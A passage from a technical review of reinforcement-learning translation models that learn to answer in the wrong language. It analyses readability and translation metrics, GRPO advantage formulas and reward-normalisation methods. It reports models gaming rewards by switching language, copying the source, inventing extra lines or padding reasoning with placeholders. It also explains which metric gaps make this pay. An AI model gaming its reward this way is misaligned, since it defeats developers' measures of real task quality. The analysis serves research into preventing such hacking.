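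In Ichihara and colleagues' Japanese example, the model switched to English, but the source was also in English. The reward could therefore favour either English in particular or leaving the source untranslated. Liu and colleagues' published examples include one case with a French source and several cases of switching to a third language.

| Task | Translations into the wrong language | Paraphrases of the source |
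|---|---|---|
| English to Chinese | Korean, Japanese | English |
| English to Spanish | Portuguese | None shown |
| English to Polish | Slovak | None shown |
| French to German | Italian | French |

A paraphrase is in English only when the source is. The study labels the paraphrase of the French sentence "English", but it is in French. Most of the translations are in a language related to the target language or spoken nearby, such as Portuguese for Spanish or Slovak for Polish. This would make sense if training had reinforced confusions that the model already had. However, these are a few selected examples, and Liu and colleagues don't say which model wrote each one or which languages made up the 92.43%.

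The test scores rule out a general switch to English. After training on MetricX alone, the average xCOMET score for translation into the seven test languages was 0.13 out of 100, with every wrong-language translation given the minimum score. English was one of the seven, so its average was at most about 0.9, down from 88.67 before training, which means the trained model almost never produced a usable English translation. A model that always answered in English would have kept a much higher score when English was the correct language.

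These scores are even lower than a wrong-language rate of 92.43% would suggest. One possible reason is that the scores cover only the languages that xCOMET supports, and the wrong-language rate may have been lower in the others.

The NLLB results are also the reverse of what a pull towards English would produce: translation from Ukrainian into English collapsed, while translation from English into Ukrainian improved slightly. He and colleagues don't name the languages that NLLB switched to. They print one wrong-language translation, which is in German although the task asked for English.

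Models can therefore switch to languages other than English. They often switch to English because many translation experiments start from English text, and a model that paraphrases or copies an English source will produce English. A readability reward could still favour English, but the QE experiments don't test that.

### Other translation systems trained by reinforcement learning

Some developers have used similar rewards without reporting a change of language. In *MT-R1-Zero*, Feng, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters to translate between English and Chinese. In one version, the reward for translation quality came from COMETKiwi, a QE model. The only other reward was for putting the model's reasoning and its translation between the right tags. There was no language check or KL penalty.

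For English to Chinese, the 7-billion-parameter model's COMETKiwi score rose from 63.38 to 72.07, while its BLEU score fell from 31.14 to 23.07. BLEU would have fallen close to zero if the model had stopped writing in Chinese altogether. If wrong-language output explained the entire fall and the other translations stayed as good as before, about a quarter of the translations would have been in the wrong language. The true share was probably much smaller. The 3-billion-parameter model's BLEU score rose from 15.90 to 24.32. Feng and colleagues attribute the larger model's fall to freer translations that keep the meaning but use different words from the reference.

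This run makes it hard to attribute the language switch in LLaMAX to a weak KL penalty. Both teams used GRPO with eight outputs per prompt and the same peak learning rate, and only the run without a KL penalty mostly stayed in the target language. The choice of languages may matter more. Chinese and English are two of the best-supported languages in Qwen2.5, so the model may rarely have produced translations in the wrong language for training to reinforce.

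Feng and colleagues also trained models on several Germanic languages and Chinese, with COMET as the reward. They report steady improvement, but only on COMET and xCOMET. These results are weak evidence that the models stayed in the target language, because COMET rose during NLLB's collapse and xCOMET can score a Korean translation above a Chinese one.

At the start of training, the models usually reasoned in English before translating. By the end, they often reasoned in the target language, even for language pairs they had not trained on, such as English to Japanese. COMETKiwi scored only the final translation, so this change did not directly raise the reward and is not reward hacking. Feng and colleagues do describe reward hacking in some Llama and Tower models, which filled the reasoning section with placeholder text to earn the reward for correct formatting.

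Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Translation with Thought*, saw a similar split between scores but judged it less favourably, calling it reward hacking. When COMET or COMETKiwi was the only measure of quality in the reward, BLEU fell rapidly, and they report that the model wrote vague paraphrases or copied words from the source. Copied source words are a partial form of wrong-language output, but Ye and colleagues give no figure for how often they appeared. When they added BLEU to the reward, BLEU and COMET rose together.

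The two teams disagree about how to read a falling BLEU score. Free translation, vague translation and untranslated words can all lower BLEU while a QE score rises. A count of output languages would have identified at least some of the untranslated text, but neither team published one.

*RIVAL* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports a different kind of reward hacking, and no language switching. The researchers wanted to improve Qwen2.5-7B-Chat's English translations of Chinese video subtitles, so they trained a reward model to prefer GPT-4o's translations to Qwen's. The reward model distinguished the two with 99.5% accuracy. During GRPO training, however, Qwen began to add translations of lines that were not in the source, and the reward kept rising. Li and colleagues attribute this to the fixed reward model, which was trained on Qwen's early translations and could not score its later ones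 reliably.

The largest models in this group are Google's TranslateGemma models, with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. Their reward included MetricX without a reference, as in the LLaMAX run, and the *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (Google Translate Research Team, 2026) describes four other components. One was chrF, which compared each output with a translation written by Google's Gemini and would give a very low score to text in the wrong script. Another penalised phrases that a native speaker would be unlikely to use. The remaining two were a model that marks translation errors and a general reward model for tasks such as following instructions.

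The *TranslateGemma Technical Report* does not discuss wrong-language output or describe an explicit language check in its main text. It reports an evaluation in which professional translators marked errors in ten language directions. The 27-billion-parameter model did better than the original Gemma 3 in seven of them, including English to Chinese and English to Korean, and about equally well in the two directions into German. It did worse from Japanese to English, which the developers attributed to mistranslated names. A widespread switch of language would have been obvious to these translators, so TranslateGemma shows that developers can use MetricX in a reward without causing one. However, the evaluation cannot separate the effect of the other rewards from that of the larger model or its earlier training on example translations.

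## How the scoring functions rate text in the wrong language

Scoring text in the wrong language and comparing the result with the score for text in the target language is a more direct way to find out what a scoring function rewards than training a model. Simple arithmetic shows that jReadability rates almost any English sentence as easier than the easiest Japanese. For TRank, the best evidence still comes from the training results, which point to a smaller advantage for non-Chinese text. Researchers have tested some translation metrics directly and found that a translation in the wrong language can lose much of its score or almost none of it, and in some examples scores higher.

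### The formula for Japanese

jReadability starts from a constant and subtracts an amount for each of five features of the text:

```
score = 11.724
        - 0.056 x mean number of words per sentence
        - 0.126 x percentage of words of Chinese origin
        - 0.042 x percentage of native Japanese words
        - 0.145 x percentage of verbs
        - 0.044 x percentage of auxiliary verbs (or particles)
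```

Higher scores mean easier text. Each of the six levels covers one point, and the easiest ends at about 6.5. Lee and Hasebe's *Readability measurement of Japanese texts based on levelled corpora* includes a worked example for a beginners' passage of nine short sentences, such as "I like ramen". The table compares that passage with Llama's 14-word English sentence from the opening example, assuming that the software finds none of the Japanese word classes in English.

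| Feature | Japanese passage | Points subtracted | English sentence | Points subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words per sentence | 8.56 | 0.48 | 14 | 0.78 |
| Chinese-origin words | 9.09% | 1.15 | 0% | 0 |
| Native Japanese words | 63.64% | 2.67 | 0% | 0 |
| Verbs | 2.60% | 0.38 | 0% | 0 |
| Auxiliary verbs or particles | 22.08% | 0.97 | 0% | 0 |
| **Score** | | **6.08** | | **10.94** |

The English sentence scores nearly five levels above a passage for beginners. The figures for the Japanese passage are correct only if punctuation marks count as words. Counting the comma in the English sentence the same way lowers its score slightly, to 10.88.

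English text scores so high because every feature in the formula lowers the score and English has only one of them. Even native Japanese words, which Lee and Hasebe regard as mostly basic, account for almost half of the points that the beginners' passage loses. These deductions do no harm when the formula compares Japanese texts, since all Japanese text consists largely of native and Chinese-origin words. The formula worked well when Lee and Hasebe tested it on 172 passages from past papers of the Japanese-Language Proficiency Test. It placed all 11 passages from the lowest level in the two elementary bands, and 72 of the 78 from the highest level in the upper-intermediate or lower-advanced band.

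An English sentence's score depends only on its length. It would need more than 93 words to fall to 6.5, and a 14-word sentence from a tax code would score the same as one from a nursery rhyme. The source sentence in the opening example, as Ichihara and colleagues print it, has 15 words and would score 10.88 if the comma marks are ignored. Llama's simplified version scores 10.94 on the same basis, so the model could have got nearly all of the readability score by copying the source.

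These figures depend on how jReadability classifies English words. It splits Japanese text into words using a program called MeCab and the UniDic dictionary. Neither the PyPI page for the Python version nor the description of *Unidic Lite*, a small package of the dictionary's 2013 edition, covers how the software treats English words. If it classified all 14 words as native Japanese nouns, the score would still be 6.74. The score would fall to an ordinary level only if the software often classified them as verbs or Chinese-origin words, which seems unlikely for words in the Latin alphabet.

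The formula also favours text that is only partly English. In the beginners' passage, which has 77 words counting punctuation, replacing one Chinese-origin noun with a native Japanese noun would raise the score by about 0.11, while replacing it with an English noun would raise it by about 0.16. The formula therefore rewards inserting English more than the kind of simplification a writer of Easy Japanese would make. This fits the Qwen output that left an artwork's title in English and got the maximum readability score. The same applies to foreign loanwords in Japanese script. Hasebe and Lee show the software classifying *birudingu* ("building") as a foreign word, a category the formula ignores.

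Sources differ on what the fifth feature counts. Lee and Hasebe list it as auxiliary verbs, such as the polite ending *desu*, as does the PyPI page for an early release of the Python version. The page for a later release lists it as particles, the short words such as *wa* and *ga* that mark a noun's role. The later page is probably right, because the 22.08% in the worked example is 17 words out of 77, and by a hand count the passage has 17 particles but only 16 auxiliary verbs.

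The change makes no difference to English, which has neither class, but it may matter for Japanese. The two releases score the same short greeting about the weather at 5.60 and 6.44, a difference of most of a level. Swapping auxiliary verbs for particles would have lowered the score, so the software must also have changed in some other way. The scores would make sense if the later release no longer counts the *gozai* in *ohayō gozaimasu* ("good morning") as a verb. Ichihara and colleagues do not say in their main text which implementation they used.

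Lee and Hasebe warn that a score below 0.5 or above 6.4 can mean that a text has features the formula cannot handle. By their rule, the English sentence's score is not a valid measure of readability. If the reward had given no credit for scores above 6.4, the English sentence would have earned nothing, but neither would the greeting, which really is easy Japanese.

Ichihara and colleagues do not explain in their main text how they rescaled the raw score for the reward. Mapping the six Japanese levels evenly onto the reward scale would give the English sentence about 1.74, not the published 0.99. They may have capped the score or used some other formula. With a cap, English could at most equal the score of the easiest Japanese. It would still score far higher than most translations of news text, which are much harder to read.

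### The model for Chinese

TRank is a neural network, so its treatment of English can't be worked out from a short formula. What is known is how Trokhymovych and colleagues trained it. They used 80% of their 112,342 pairs of English articles for training, taking only the introduction of each article. The network scores both texts in a pair, and training reduces this quantity:

```
loss = max(0, margin - (score of harder text - score of easier text))
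```

The loss is zero once the harder text scores higher than the easier one by at least the margin. Otherwise, training raises the harder text's score relative to the easier one's.

All the training pairs are in English, so training never compares a Chinese text with an English one and doesn't establish how scores in the two languages should relate. The tests in other languages also compare only articles in the same language. If TRank rated every Chinese text three points too hard, it would still put easy and hard Chinese articles in the right order, and its accuracy would not change. Its high accuracy in those tests is therefore no evidence that scores in different languages are comparable.

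In English, a TRank score of 0 roughly separates ordinary from simplified articles, and corresponds to about nine years of schooling on the Flesch–Kincaid scale, a standard readability formula for English. The median score is about 1 for English Wikipedia, −2.04 for its simplified edition, 2.02 for Italian Wikipedia and −0.32 for Hungarian Wikipedia. Trokhymovych and colleagues interpret gaps between languages as differences in readability, though they acknowledge that scores in languages other than English are approximations and recommend checking them with comprehension tests. Their interpretation may be correct, but TRank could also be giving Italian text higher scores than Hungarian text of the same difficulty.

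They also designed TRank for whole articles, and every text in their data has at least three sentences. Ichihara and colleagues used it to score translations that could be as short as one sentence. Untrained Llama's translations into Chinese averaged −2.44, which is easier than the median article in simplified English. The translations may have been very simple, or the score may be a side effect of their length or language.

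Ichihara and colleagues do not report how TRank scores differ between Chinese and non-Chinese text, but their training results allow a rough estimate. Under GRPO and Dr. GRPO, Llama's share of non-Chinese output rose by 54 to 56 percentage points, its TRank score fell by 0.54 to 0.71 (lower means easier) and its BLEURT score fell by 0.07 to 0.09.

If the scores changed only because more of the output was in another language, the averages imply that non-Chinese text scored 1.0 to 1.3 points easier than Chinese text on TRank and 0.13 to 0.16 lower on BLEURT. If the two scores were simply added, the gain in readability would be several times the loss in translation quality.

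The real gap on TRank is probably smaller, because training also seems to have made the Chinese simpler. After MO-GRPO, Llama wrote less non-Chinese text than before training (5.6%), yet its TRank score still improved slightly, to −2.55. Qwen reached −3.20 under GRPO, apparently while writing mostly in Chinese, so a model can score very well on TRank without changing language. On jReadability, by contrast, no ordinary Japanese text can score as well as English unless the score has a cap.

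The scoring functions probably still gave non-Chinese text some advantage, since the switch largely disappeared when the reward penalised it. BLEURT should favour Chinese, the language of its reference translations, so TRank is the likely source of the incentive. But this is an inference from training, and it does not explain why TRank would favour non-Chinese text. TRank was trained on simplified English, so it may rate short, plain English as especially easy. It may also rate Chinese as harder in general, or the non-Chinese outputs may have been shorter. Scoring the same sentences in both languages would help to separate these explanations, and this would be easy to do because TRank's code is public.

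### Translation metrics with a reference

A metric that uses a human reference translation gets some information about the target language from the reference. In *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET*, Zouhar, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested how much this helps. They took one online system's translations of English texts into Russian, Ukrainian and Chinese and swapped them between languages, so that COMET compared a Ukrainian translation with a Russian reference, for example. For comparison, they scored empty outputs and fluent sentences in the right language that were unrelated to the source.

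| Output | Russian required | Ukrainian required | Chinese required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian translation | 0.853 | 0.807 | 0.655 |
| Ukrainian translation | 0.797 | 0.832 | 0.644 |
| Chinese translation | 0.536 | 0.540 | 0.862 |
| Unrelated text in the required language | 0.463 | 0.472 | 0.435 |
| Empty output | 0.316 | 0.329 | 0.391 |

COMET gave the highest score to the right language in all three cases, but the margin was sometimes tiny. When the task required Ukrainian, a Russian translation scored only 0.025 lower than the system's Ukrainian one. That is about 5% of the gap between the Ukrainian translation's score and the 0.329 given to an empty output. The penalty was much larger for a more distant language. When the task required Russian, a Chinese translation scored 0.317 lower than the Russian one, though still higher than unrelated Russian text.

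The order of the last comparison may not matter much to someone who reads only Russian, since they can use neither text, but the small drop in score between related languages matters more for training. A model that translates badly into Ukrainian but well into Russian could raise its COMET score by switching to Russian. This could explain why He and colleagues, using the same version of COMET, saw their NLLB model's score for Czech to Ukrainian rise from 57.3 to 73.8 while its BLEURT and chrF scores collapsed. On Zouhar and colleagues' test, Russian text scored the equivalent of 80.7 when the task required Ukrainian, well above NLLB's starting point. But the two studies used different source texts, and He and colleagues do not report which language NLLB wrote instead.

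Zouhar and colleagues did not test English output, so their results don't show how COMET scores a copy or paraphrase of an English source. They didn't test BLEURT either. The penalty estimated from the Chinese training runs, 0.13 to 0.16, is close to the 0.12 gap between the English and Japanese outputs in the opening example. A penalty of this size is real but modest for a failure to translate at all.

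Earlier work had pointed to both problems. Zouhar and colleagues cite Amrhein and colleagues (2022), who created the ACES test set of translation errors and suggested that COMET metrics do not handle output in the wrong language well. That work compared pairs of translations, whereas the swapped outputs show how the loss varies with the language. A paper by He and colleagues cites *BLEURT Has Universal Translations* (Yan and colleagues, 2023) for a similar failure when training a model to raise BLEURT. Neither citation includes a figure for text in the wrong language.

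BLEU and chrF count matching words or characters, so they give text in the wrong language a much lower score when its script differs from the reference's. They are less reliable at penalizing the wrong language when the two languages share an alphabet and many similar words, as Spanish and Portuguese do.

### Translation metrics without a reference

A quality estimation (QE) model does not normally receive the name of the target language, so its score can't reflect whether a German translation of a Chinese sentence should have been in English. Zouhar and colleagues left COMETKiwi, a QE model, out of their language test for this reason.

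He and colleagues give the example of the heading about Red Label whisky, which was supposed to be translated into English. COMET-QE-DA scored a correct English translation at 2.84 and a German one at 4.58. The German, "So trinkt man Red-Label-Whisky", is a natural way to say "How to drink Red Label whisky", while the English, "The rule of drinking Red Label Whisky", is correct but stilted. The scores could therefore reflect a real difference in fluency, with no penalty for the wrong language. This is one short heading that He and colleagues chose to illustrate a fault, so it isn't enough to show whether COMET-QE-DA tends to prefer German.

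Liu and colleagues illustrate the same fault with an English sentence about gymnastics safety that the model was supposed to translate into Chinese. MetricX scores here run from −25 to 0, so higher is better in both columns.

| Output | xCOMET | MetricX |
|---|---|---|
| Korean translation | 97.90 | −2.36 |
| English paraphrase of the source | 99.19 (printed as −99.19) | −3.08 |
| Chinese translation, written twice, with wrong names | 89.97 | −2.91 |
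| Chinese translation with invented content | 81.06 | −2.05 |

The minus sign on the paraphrase's xCOMET score is almost certainly a misprint, since xCOMET doesn't give large negative scores. If so, xCOMET rated both outputs in the wrong language, the Korean translation and the English paraphrase, above both Chinese ones. MetricX ranked the Chinese translation with invented content first and the Korean translation second. Its four scores are within about one point of each other on a 25-point scale, so it barely penalized the English paraphrase, even though that output isn't a translation.

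The example doesn't include a correct Chinese translation, so it shows only that a Korean translation can outscore a flawed Chinese one. That may still be enough to cause problems in training, because a model that is weak in the target language may not produce a good translation that could outscore the Korean one.

The English paraphrase also shows that the missing name of the target language is only part of the problem. A QE model receives both the source and the output, and no translation task has English as both the source and target language, so the model could in principle learn to give English paraphrases of English sources a very low score. But developers train these models on human ratings of text that comes mostly from real translation systems, which probably includes few fluent paraphrases in the source language.

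### Why some languages may score higher than others

If a scoring function's ratings depend on the language, a model could gain by switching even if it wrote no better in the other language. Zouhar and colleagues found evidence that COMET's scores depend partly on the language pair. COMET learns from human ratings of competition entries, and the average ratings differ widely between language pairs. On a scale from 0 to 1, translations from English averaged 0.841 into German, 0.775 into Chinese and 0.514 into Gujarati. These averages reflect both the quality of the systems that entered and how each group of annotators used the scale.

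To see whether COMET picks up such differences, researchers trained new versions of it on altered data. Removing the lowest quarter of the ratings for English to Chinese raised COMET's average score for a fixed set of Chinese translations from 0.770 to 0.789. Removing the highest quarter instead lowered it to 0.751. Since the translations stayed the same, these changes came entirely from the ratings in the training data.

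This suggests another way for a model to gain from the wrong language. If a model is asked to translate English into Gujarati but answers in German, a QE model might start from the high scores typical of English-to-German translation. Zouhar and colleagues did not test this, and the shifts in their experiment were only about 0.02. The natural gap between German and Gujarati is much larger, but it is unknown how much of it carries over to the scores of a finished metric. If the effect is real, it would tend to pull models towards languages that translation systems already handle well, which need not include English.

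### Scores for matching words

Liu and colleagues also used a score that rewards a translation for covering every word of the source and adding nothing. It relies on BGE-M3, a multilingual model that represents words as lists of numbers, with similar numbers for words of similar meaning in any language. The software pairs matching words in the source and the output, then combines the share of output words that have a match with the share of source words that have one.

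This lowers the score for invented or missing content, but a word copied from the source matches itself perfectly. Liu and colleagues warn that the score can be disproportionately high for translations with copied words, and that training on it can lead to code-switching. A Korean translation could also score well on a Chinese task, because the score compares meanings regardless of language. Like MetricX, the word-matching score can therefore be high for text in the wrong language, and adding the two scores together does not remove this weakness.

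### Newer metrics

The translation metrics in these tests date from 2021 to 2024. It is still unclear whether later ones, such as MetricX-25, penalise text in the wrong language. Better agreement with human ratings would not show that they do. If almost all ordinary competition entries are in the right language, a metric can rank them very accurately even if it doesn't penalise the wrong language.

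Large language models are more promising for detecting the wrong language, because a developer can name the target language in the prompt. Liu and colleagues used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to judge their final translations, partly because Gemini models had come first in the 2025 WMT competition for translation metrics. They also gave it a reference translation. They still applied the same separate language check to its scores as to those of xCOMET and MetricX, rather than relying on it to detect the wrong language.

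## The mathematics of why training favours the wrong language

When the reward is a sum of two scores, a large gain on one can outweigh a loss on the other. In the opening example, the English output scored 0.59 higher than the Japanese one for readability and only 0.12 lower on BLEURT, so its total was 1.56 against 1.09. BLEURT would need about 4.9 times the weight of readability (0.59 divided by 0.12) to reverse the order. That figure comes from one sentence, and another could need a very different weight.

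Suppose one model sampled both outputs for the same prompt. Their totals average 1.325 and each is 0.235 from that average, so the standard deviation is also 0.235, and GRPO gives English an advantage of +1 and Japanese −1. In a group of two, these advantages are the same however small the lead is. With a BLEURT weight of 4.8, English would lead by only 0.014, but training would favour it just as strongly.

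### How a reward's spread determines its influence

For any number of rewards and outputs, GRPO's advantage is:

```
advantage = (output's total reward - group's average total reward)
            / standard deviation of the group's total rewards
```

Ichihara and colleagues worked out the correlation between each reward and this advantage. In what follows, s_i is the standard deviation of reward i, s is the standard deviation of the total reward, and C_i is the sum of reward i's covariances with the other rewards.

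1. The covariance of reward i with the total is its own variance plus its covariances with the other rewards, or s_i² + C_i.
2. Subtracting the average leaves this unchanged, and dividing the total by s divides the covariance by s.
3. The advantage has a standard deviation of 1, so dividing by s_i turns the covariance into a correlation.

The result is their Theorem 1:

```
correlation of reward i with the advantage = (s_i² + C_i) / (s × s_i)
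```

If the rewards are uncorrelated, this simplifies to s_i / s, so rewards that vary more have more influence. The theorem assumes an unlimited number of outputs per prompt. In a real group of eight, the formula holds with values computed from that group, so a reward's influence changes from prompt to prompt. The formula also holds for Dr. GRPO, because dividing every advantage in a group by the same number doesn't affect a correlation.

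On literary text, untrained Llama's Japanese readability scores had a standard deviation of 0.204 and its BLEURT scores 0.065. If the two were uncorrelated, their total would have a standard deviation of 0.214, and the advantage would correlate at about 0.95 with readability and about 0.30 with BLEURT.

However, these spreads were calculated across 206 different test items, whereas GRPO compares several outputs for the same prompt. Much of the variation in readability could come from some source texts being harder than others, and those differences between prompts don't affect the advantage. The figures illustrate the formula but don't measure either reward's influence in training.

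The covariance term also matters, because English output scores high on readability and low on BLEURT, so the two rewards will tend to be negatively correlated in a group that contains both languages. With the same spreads and a correlation of −0.4, readability's correlation with the advantage would still be 0.95, but BLEURT's would be −0.09. Training would then slightly favour outputs with worse BLEURT scores, even though BLEURT is part of the reward. This could explain why BLEURT fell in the Llama runs instead of rising slowly.

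Ichihara and colleagues also tested the effect of spread on a simulated multi-armed bandit, a simple problem in which a program repeatedly chooses among options with uncertain payoffs. There were 50 options, and three rewards measured each option's value with random noise of standard deviation 10, 1 and 0.1. To make the task harder, they subtracted a tenth of the noisiest reward from the middle one. Over 5,000 steps, GRPO and Dr. GRPO learned the two less noisy rewards slowly or not at all, while MO-GRPO improved on all three.

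The simulation supports the claim that a reward with a large spread can outweigh the others. However, it represents the language switch poorly, because all three rewards rank the options in the same order on average. Unlike a model that answers in English, the program never has to give up one reward to gain another.

### Putting the rewards on the same scale

MO-GRPO calculates a separate advantage for each reward and then adds them up:

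```
advantage = sum over all rewards of
            (output's reward - group's average for that reward)
            / standard deviation of that reward in the group
```

After this per-reward normalisation, every reward has a variance of 1. With K rewards, the variance of the sum is K plus Y, where Y adds up the correlations between every reward and every other. The covariance of reward i with the sum is 1 plus Z_i, the sum of its correlations with the other rewards. Dividing gives Theorem 2:

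```
correlation of reward i with the advantage = (1 + Z_i) / √(K + Y)
```

For uncorrelated rewards this is 1/√K, or 0.71 each for two rewards, whatever their original spreads. Changing a score's units has no effect either. A readability score from 0 to 100 would overwhelm BLEURT in ordinary GRPO, but MO-GRPO would compute the same advantages as it would if the score ran from 0 to 1.

Two rewards always have equal influence under MO-GRPO, but three or more may not. If a developer combined BLEURT with two readability scores that were correlated at 0.9 with each other and uncorrelated with BLEURT, each readability score would have a correlation of 0.87 with the advantage, and BLEURT only 0.46. *Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method from the Chinese company Meituan that addresses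 this overlap. It normalises the rewards, then removes the correlations between them before adding them.

For the published pair, per-reward normalisation produces a tie:

| | English output | Japanese output |
|---|---|---|
| Readability advantage | +1 | −1 |
| BLEURT advantage | −1 | +1 |
| Total advantage | 0 | 0 |

Normalisation removes the preference for English, but English still ties with the requested language. Any two outputs that each win on one reward will tie, whatever their actual scores.

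In a larger group, the outcome depends on how much the Japanese outputs vary among themselves. Suppose a group has one English output and seven Japanese ones, and the English score and average Japanese score on each metric match the published pair. The English output then gets a positive advantage if its lead on readability is larger than its deficit on BLEURT, with each measured in standard deviations of the Japanese outputs. In raw scores, the lead is 4.9 times the deficit, so the English output gets a negative advantage only if the Japanese outputs vary more than 4.9 times as much in readability as in BLEURT.

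In Llama's scores on literary text, that ratio is only 3.1. If the seven Japanese outputs had those spreads and no correlation between the two scores, the English output would have an advantage of 1.62 under GRPO and 0.45 under MO-GRPO. Normalisation would weaken the push towards English but not reverse it.

For Chinese, the same rule predicts the opposite. By the earlier estimates from the training results, non-Chinese text's lead on TRank was about eight times its deficit on BLEURT, but Llama's TRank scores varied 11 to 24 times as much as its BLEURT scores on literary text, social media posts and speech. MO-GRPO should therefore push Llama away from non-Chinese output, and the share of non-Chinese output did fall below the untrained model's. The agreement is only suggestive, because the variation was also measured across test items and includes scores for some non-Chinese outputs.

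### What the theorems leave out

The two theorems describe how much influence each reward has, not what a model will learn to do. Even when a readability score dominates training, the model may only learn to write simple Japanese. For training to cause a language switch, the scoring functions must also fail to penalise the wrong language enough, and the model must sometimes sample responses in that language.

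The KL penalty must also be too weak to hold the model near its starting point. An idealised calculation shows how weak the usual setting is. If training found the exact best trade-off between the reward and the penalty, and every English output beat every Japanese one by the same amount, the result would be:

```
final odds of English = starting odds × exp(reward gap / KL coefficient)
```

With the published gap of 0.47 and the coefficient of 0.04 that Ichihara and colleagues used, training would multiply the odds of an English answer by about 127,000. A model that began with one English answer in a thousand would end up answering in English more than 99% of the time. To keep English below half of that model's answers, the coefficient would have to be about 0.07. It would have to be about 0.27 if the model began at 14.7%, which is untrained Llama's rate of non-Chinese output.

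The calculation simplifies real training, where GRPO rescales the rewards, some outputs in the right language score higher than some in the wrong one, and a run usually ends before it reaches the best trade-off. But the calculation makes it less surprising that a KL penalty of ordinary strength failed to prevent the switch.

### Badly scaled or badly specified rewards

There are two ways to diagnose the fault in these rewards. One is that they are badly scaled: BLEURT does favour the target language, but the readability score varies so much more that BLEURT has little effect. The other is that they are badly specified, because the task requires a particular language and no part of the reward checks for it. The diagnoses predict different results:

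| Test | If the problem is scaling | If the problem is specification |
|---|---|---|
| Normalise each reward | The switch stops | The switch stops only if some reward already penalises the wrong language enough |
| Add a language penalty to ordinary GRPO | The switch stops only if the penalty is large enough to compete with readability | The switch stops |
| Train on one reward that ignores language | No switch, since there is nothing to rebalance | A switch is possible |

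The scaling diagnosis fits the Chinese readability experiment well, because MO-GRPO reduced the switching without any language check. Ichihara and colleagues also avoided reward hacking in Japanese by fixing the scale of each reward before training, and they conclude that a reasonable scale matters more than normalising within each group. Their language penalty worked under ordinary GRPO too, but it was so large that this result doesn't distinguish between the diagnoses.

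When LLaMAX was rewarded for MetricX alone, wrong-language output reached 92.43%. Scaling cannot explain this result, because MO-GRPO and GRPO are the same method when there is only one reward. Bad specification is therefore the more general explanation, and scaling matters when one of the rewards partly checks the language, as BLEURT does.

Under plain addition, a third reward, for language, worth 1 for Japanese and 0 for English, would put the Japanese output of the published pair ahead by 2.09 to 1.56. A language reward worth less than 0.47 would leave English ahead. Combined with per-reward normalisation, a language reward of any size would break the tie and give Japanese an advantage of +1 and English −1.

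### When a proxy reward can be hacked

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of when a proxy reward is open to hacking. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, which for a language model means the probabilities it gives to different outputs. A proxy and a true reward are hackable if there are two policies that they rank in opposite orders:

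```
proxy(A) < proxy(B)   and   true(A) > true(B)
```

By this definition, a model that translates into Japanese and one that answers in English are enough to make the summed reward hackable. Skalse and colleagues proved that if every possible policy is allowed, including those that choose at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or one of the two rewards is constant. Almost every practical reward is therefore hackable, and the definition can't explain why Llama switched language and Qwen mostly didn't.

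Their example of a cleaning robot is more useful for judging what a developer can safely leave out. Suppose cleaning each of three rooms is worth 1 point. A proxy that rewards only two rooms is safe when the robot either cleans each room or doesn't, but a proxy that rewards only the attic ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen. Leaving things out is safe as long as the omitted things together matter less than any single thing the proxy includes. A reward for readable Japanese fails this test because being in Japanese matters more than being easy to read.

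*Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a definition closer to practice. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates it, the proxy must first correlate with the true reward under the starting policy. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it does worse on the true reward than the starting policy. *Correlated Proxies* says the correlation breaks down under optimisation. If GPT-4o-mini's preferences are used as the true reward, Llama's Chinese run looks like reward hacking on this definition and Qwen's does not, although neither run necessarily reached the proxy's maximum.

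Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how such a breakdown develops. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true judge and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. They then trained language models on the imitations. The true score rose at first and later fell while the proxy score kept rising, and this formula fitted the true score well:

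```
true score = d × (α - β × log d)
```

Here d is the square root of the KL distance from the starting model, and α and β are constants fitted to each experiment. The true score peaks when log d equals α/β − 1, and further training lowers it. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that other researchers found a similar rise and fall in methods that train directly on preferences without a reward model.

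Gao and colleagues also found that a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early and did not improve the true score at a given distance from the starting model, though they warn that this may depend on their settings. Their language models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters had almost the same gap between proxy and true scores. This suggests that size alone gives little protection against a faulty reward, but a larger model could still avoid a language switch if it rarely samples the wrong language.

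They also analyse a simple case that resembles Theorem 1, in which the proxy is the true reward plus independent noise. Selecting for a high proxy score then raises both parts in proportion to their variances. If readability were the noise and BLEURT the true reward, then with the spreads for literary text, 91% of any gain in the total would come from readability and 9% from BLEURT. The true score never falls in this case. It can fall only if something else is present, such as the negative correlation that appears when a group contains both English and Japanese outputs.

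### Later methods for combining rewards

In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) developed much the same method as MO-GRPO for a different reason. They point out that adding rewards before normalising them discards information. If one of two outputs earns nothing, GRPO gives the other the same advantage whether it earns one reward or both. *BalCapRL* (2026) proves more generally that outputs in a group with equal total rewards always get equal advantages, however different their individual rewards are. GDPO normalises each reward separately and then rescales the results across the whole training batch.

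Other methods handle conflicts between rewards differently:

- **CorrGRPO.** Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, keep the summed reward and change only the number that divides it, using the correlations between rewards instead of their covariances. This changes the size of each group's update but not its direction.
- **DVAO.** Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *DVAO*, give more weight to rewards with a larger spread. They treat a large spread as a sign of a useful training signal and a small one as noise, the opposite of the reasoning behind MO-GRPO.
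- **GD²PO.** Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GD2PO*, object that opposing advantages cancel out, as they do in the published pair. The strict version of their method drops any output that is above average on one reward and below average on another.
- **RVPO.** Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra (2026), in *RVPO*, object that a high score on one normalised reward can still make up for a failure on another. They replace the average with a soft minimum, which gives more weight to an output's worst score.

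None of these teams tested their method on a language switch. The table applies the formulas to the group of one English and seven Japanese outputs described earlier. Each method has its own scale, so only the signs are comparable.

| Method | Advantage of the English output |
|---|---|
| GRPO | +1.62 |
| DVAO | +1.19 |
| MO-GRPO, or GDPO before batch rescaling | +0.45 |
| CorrGRPO | +0.37 |
| GD²PO, strict version | 0 (dropped) |
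| RVPO, with its strength parameter at 1 | −0.79 |

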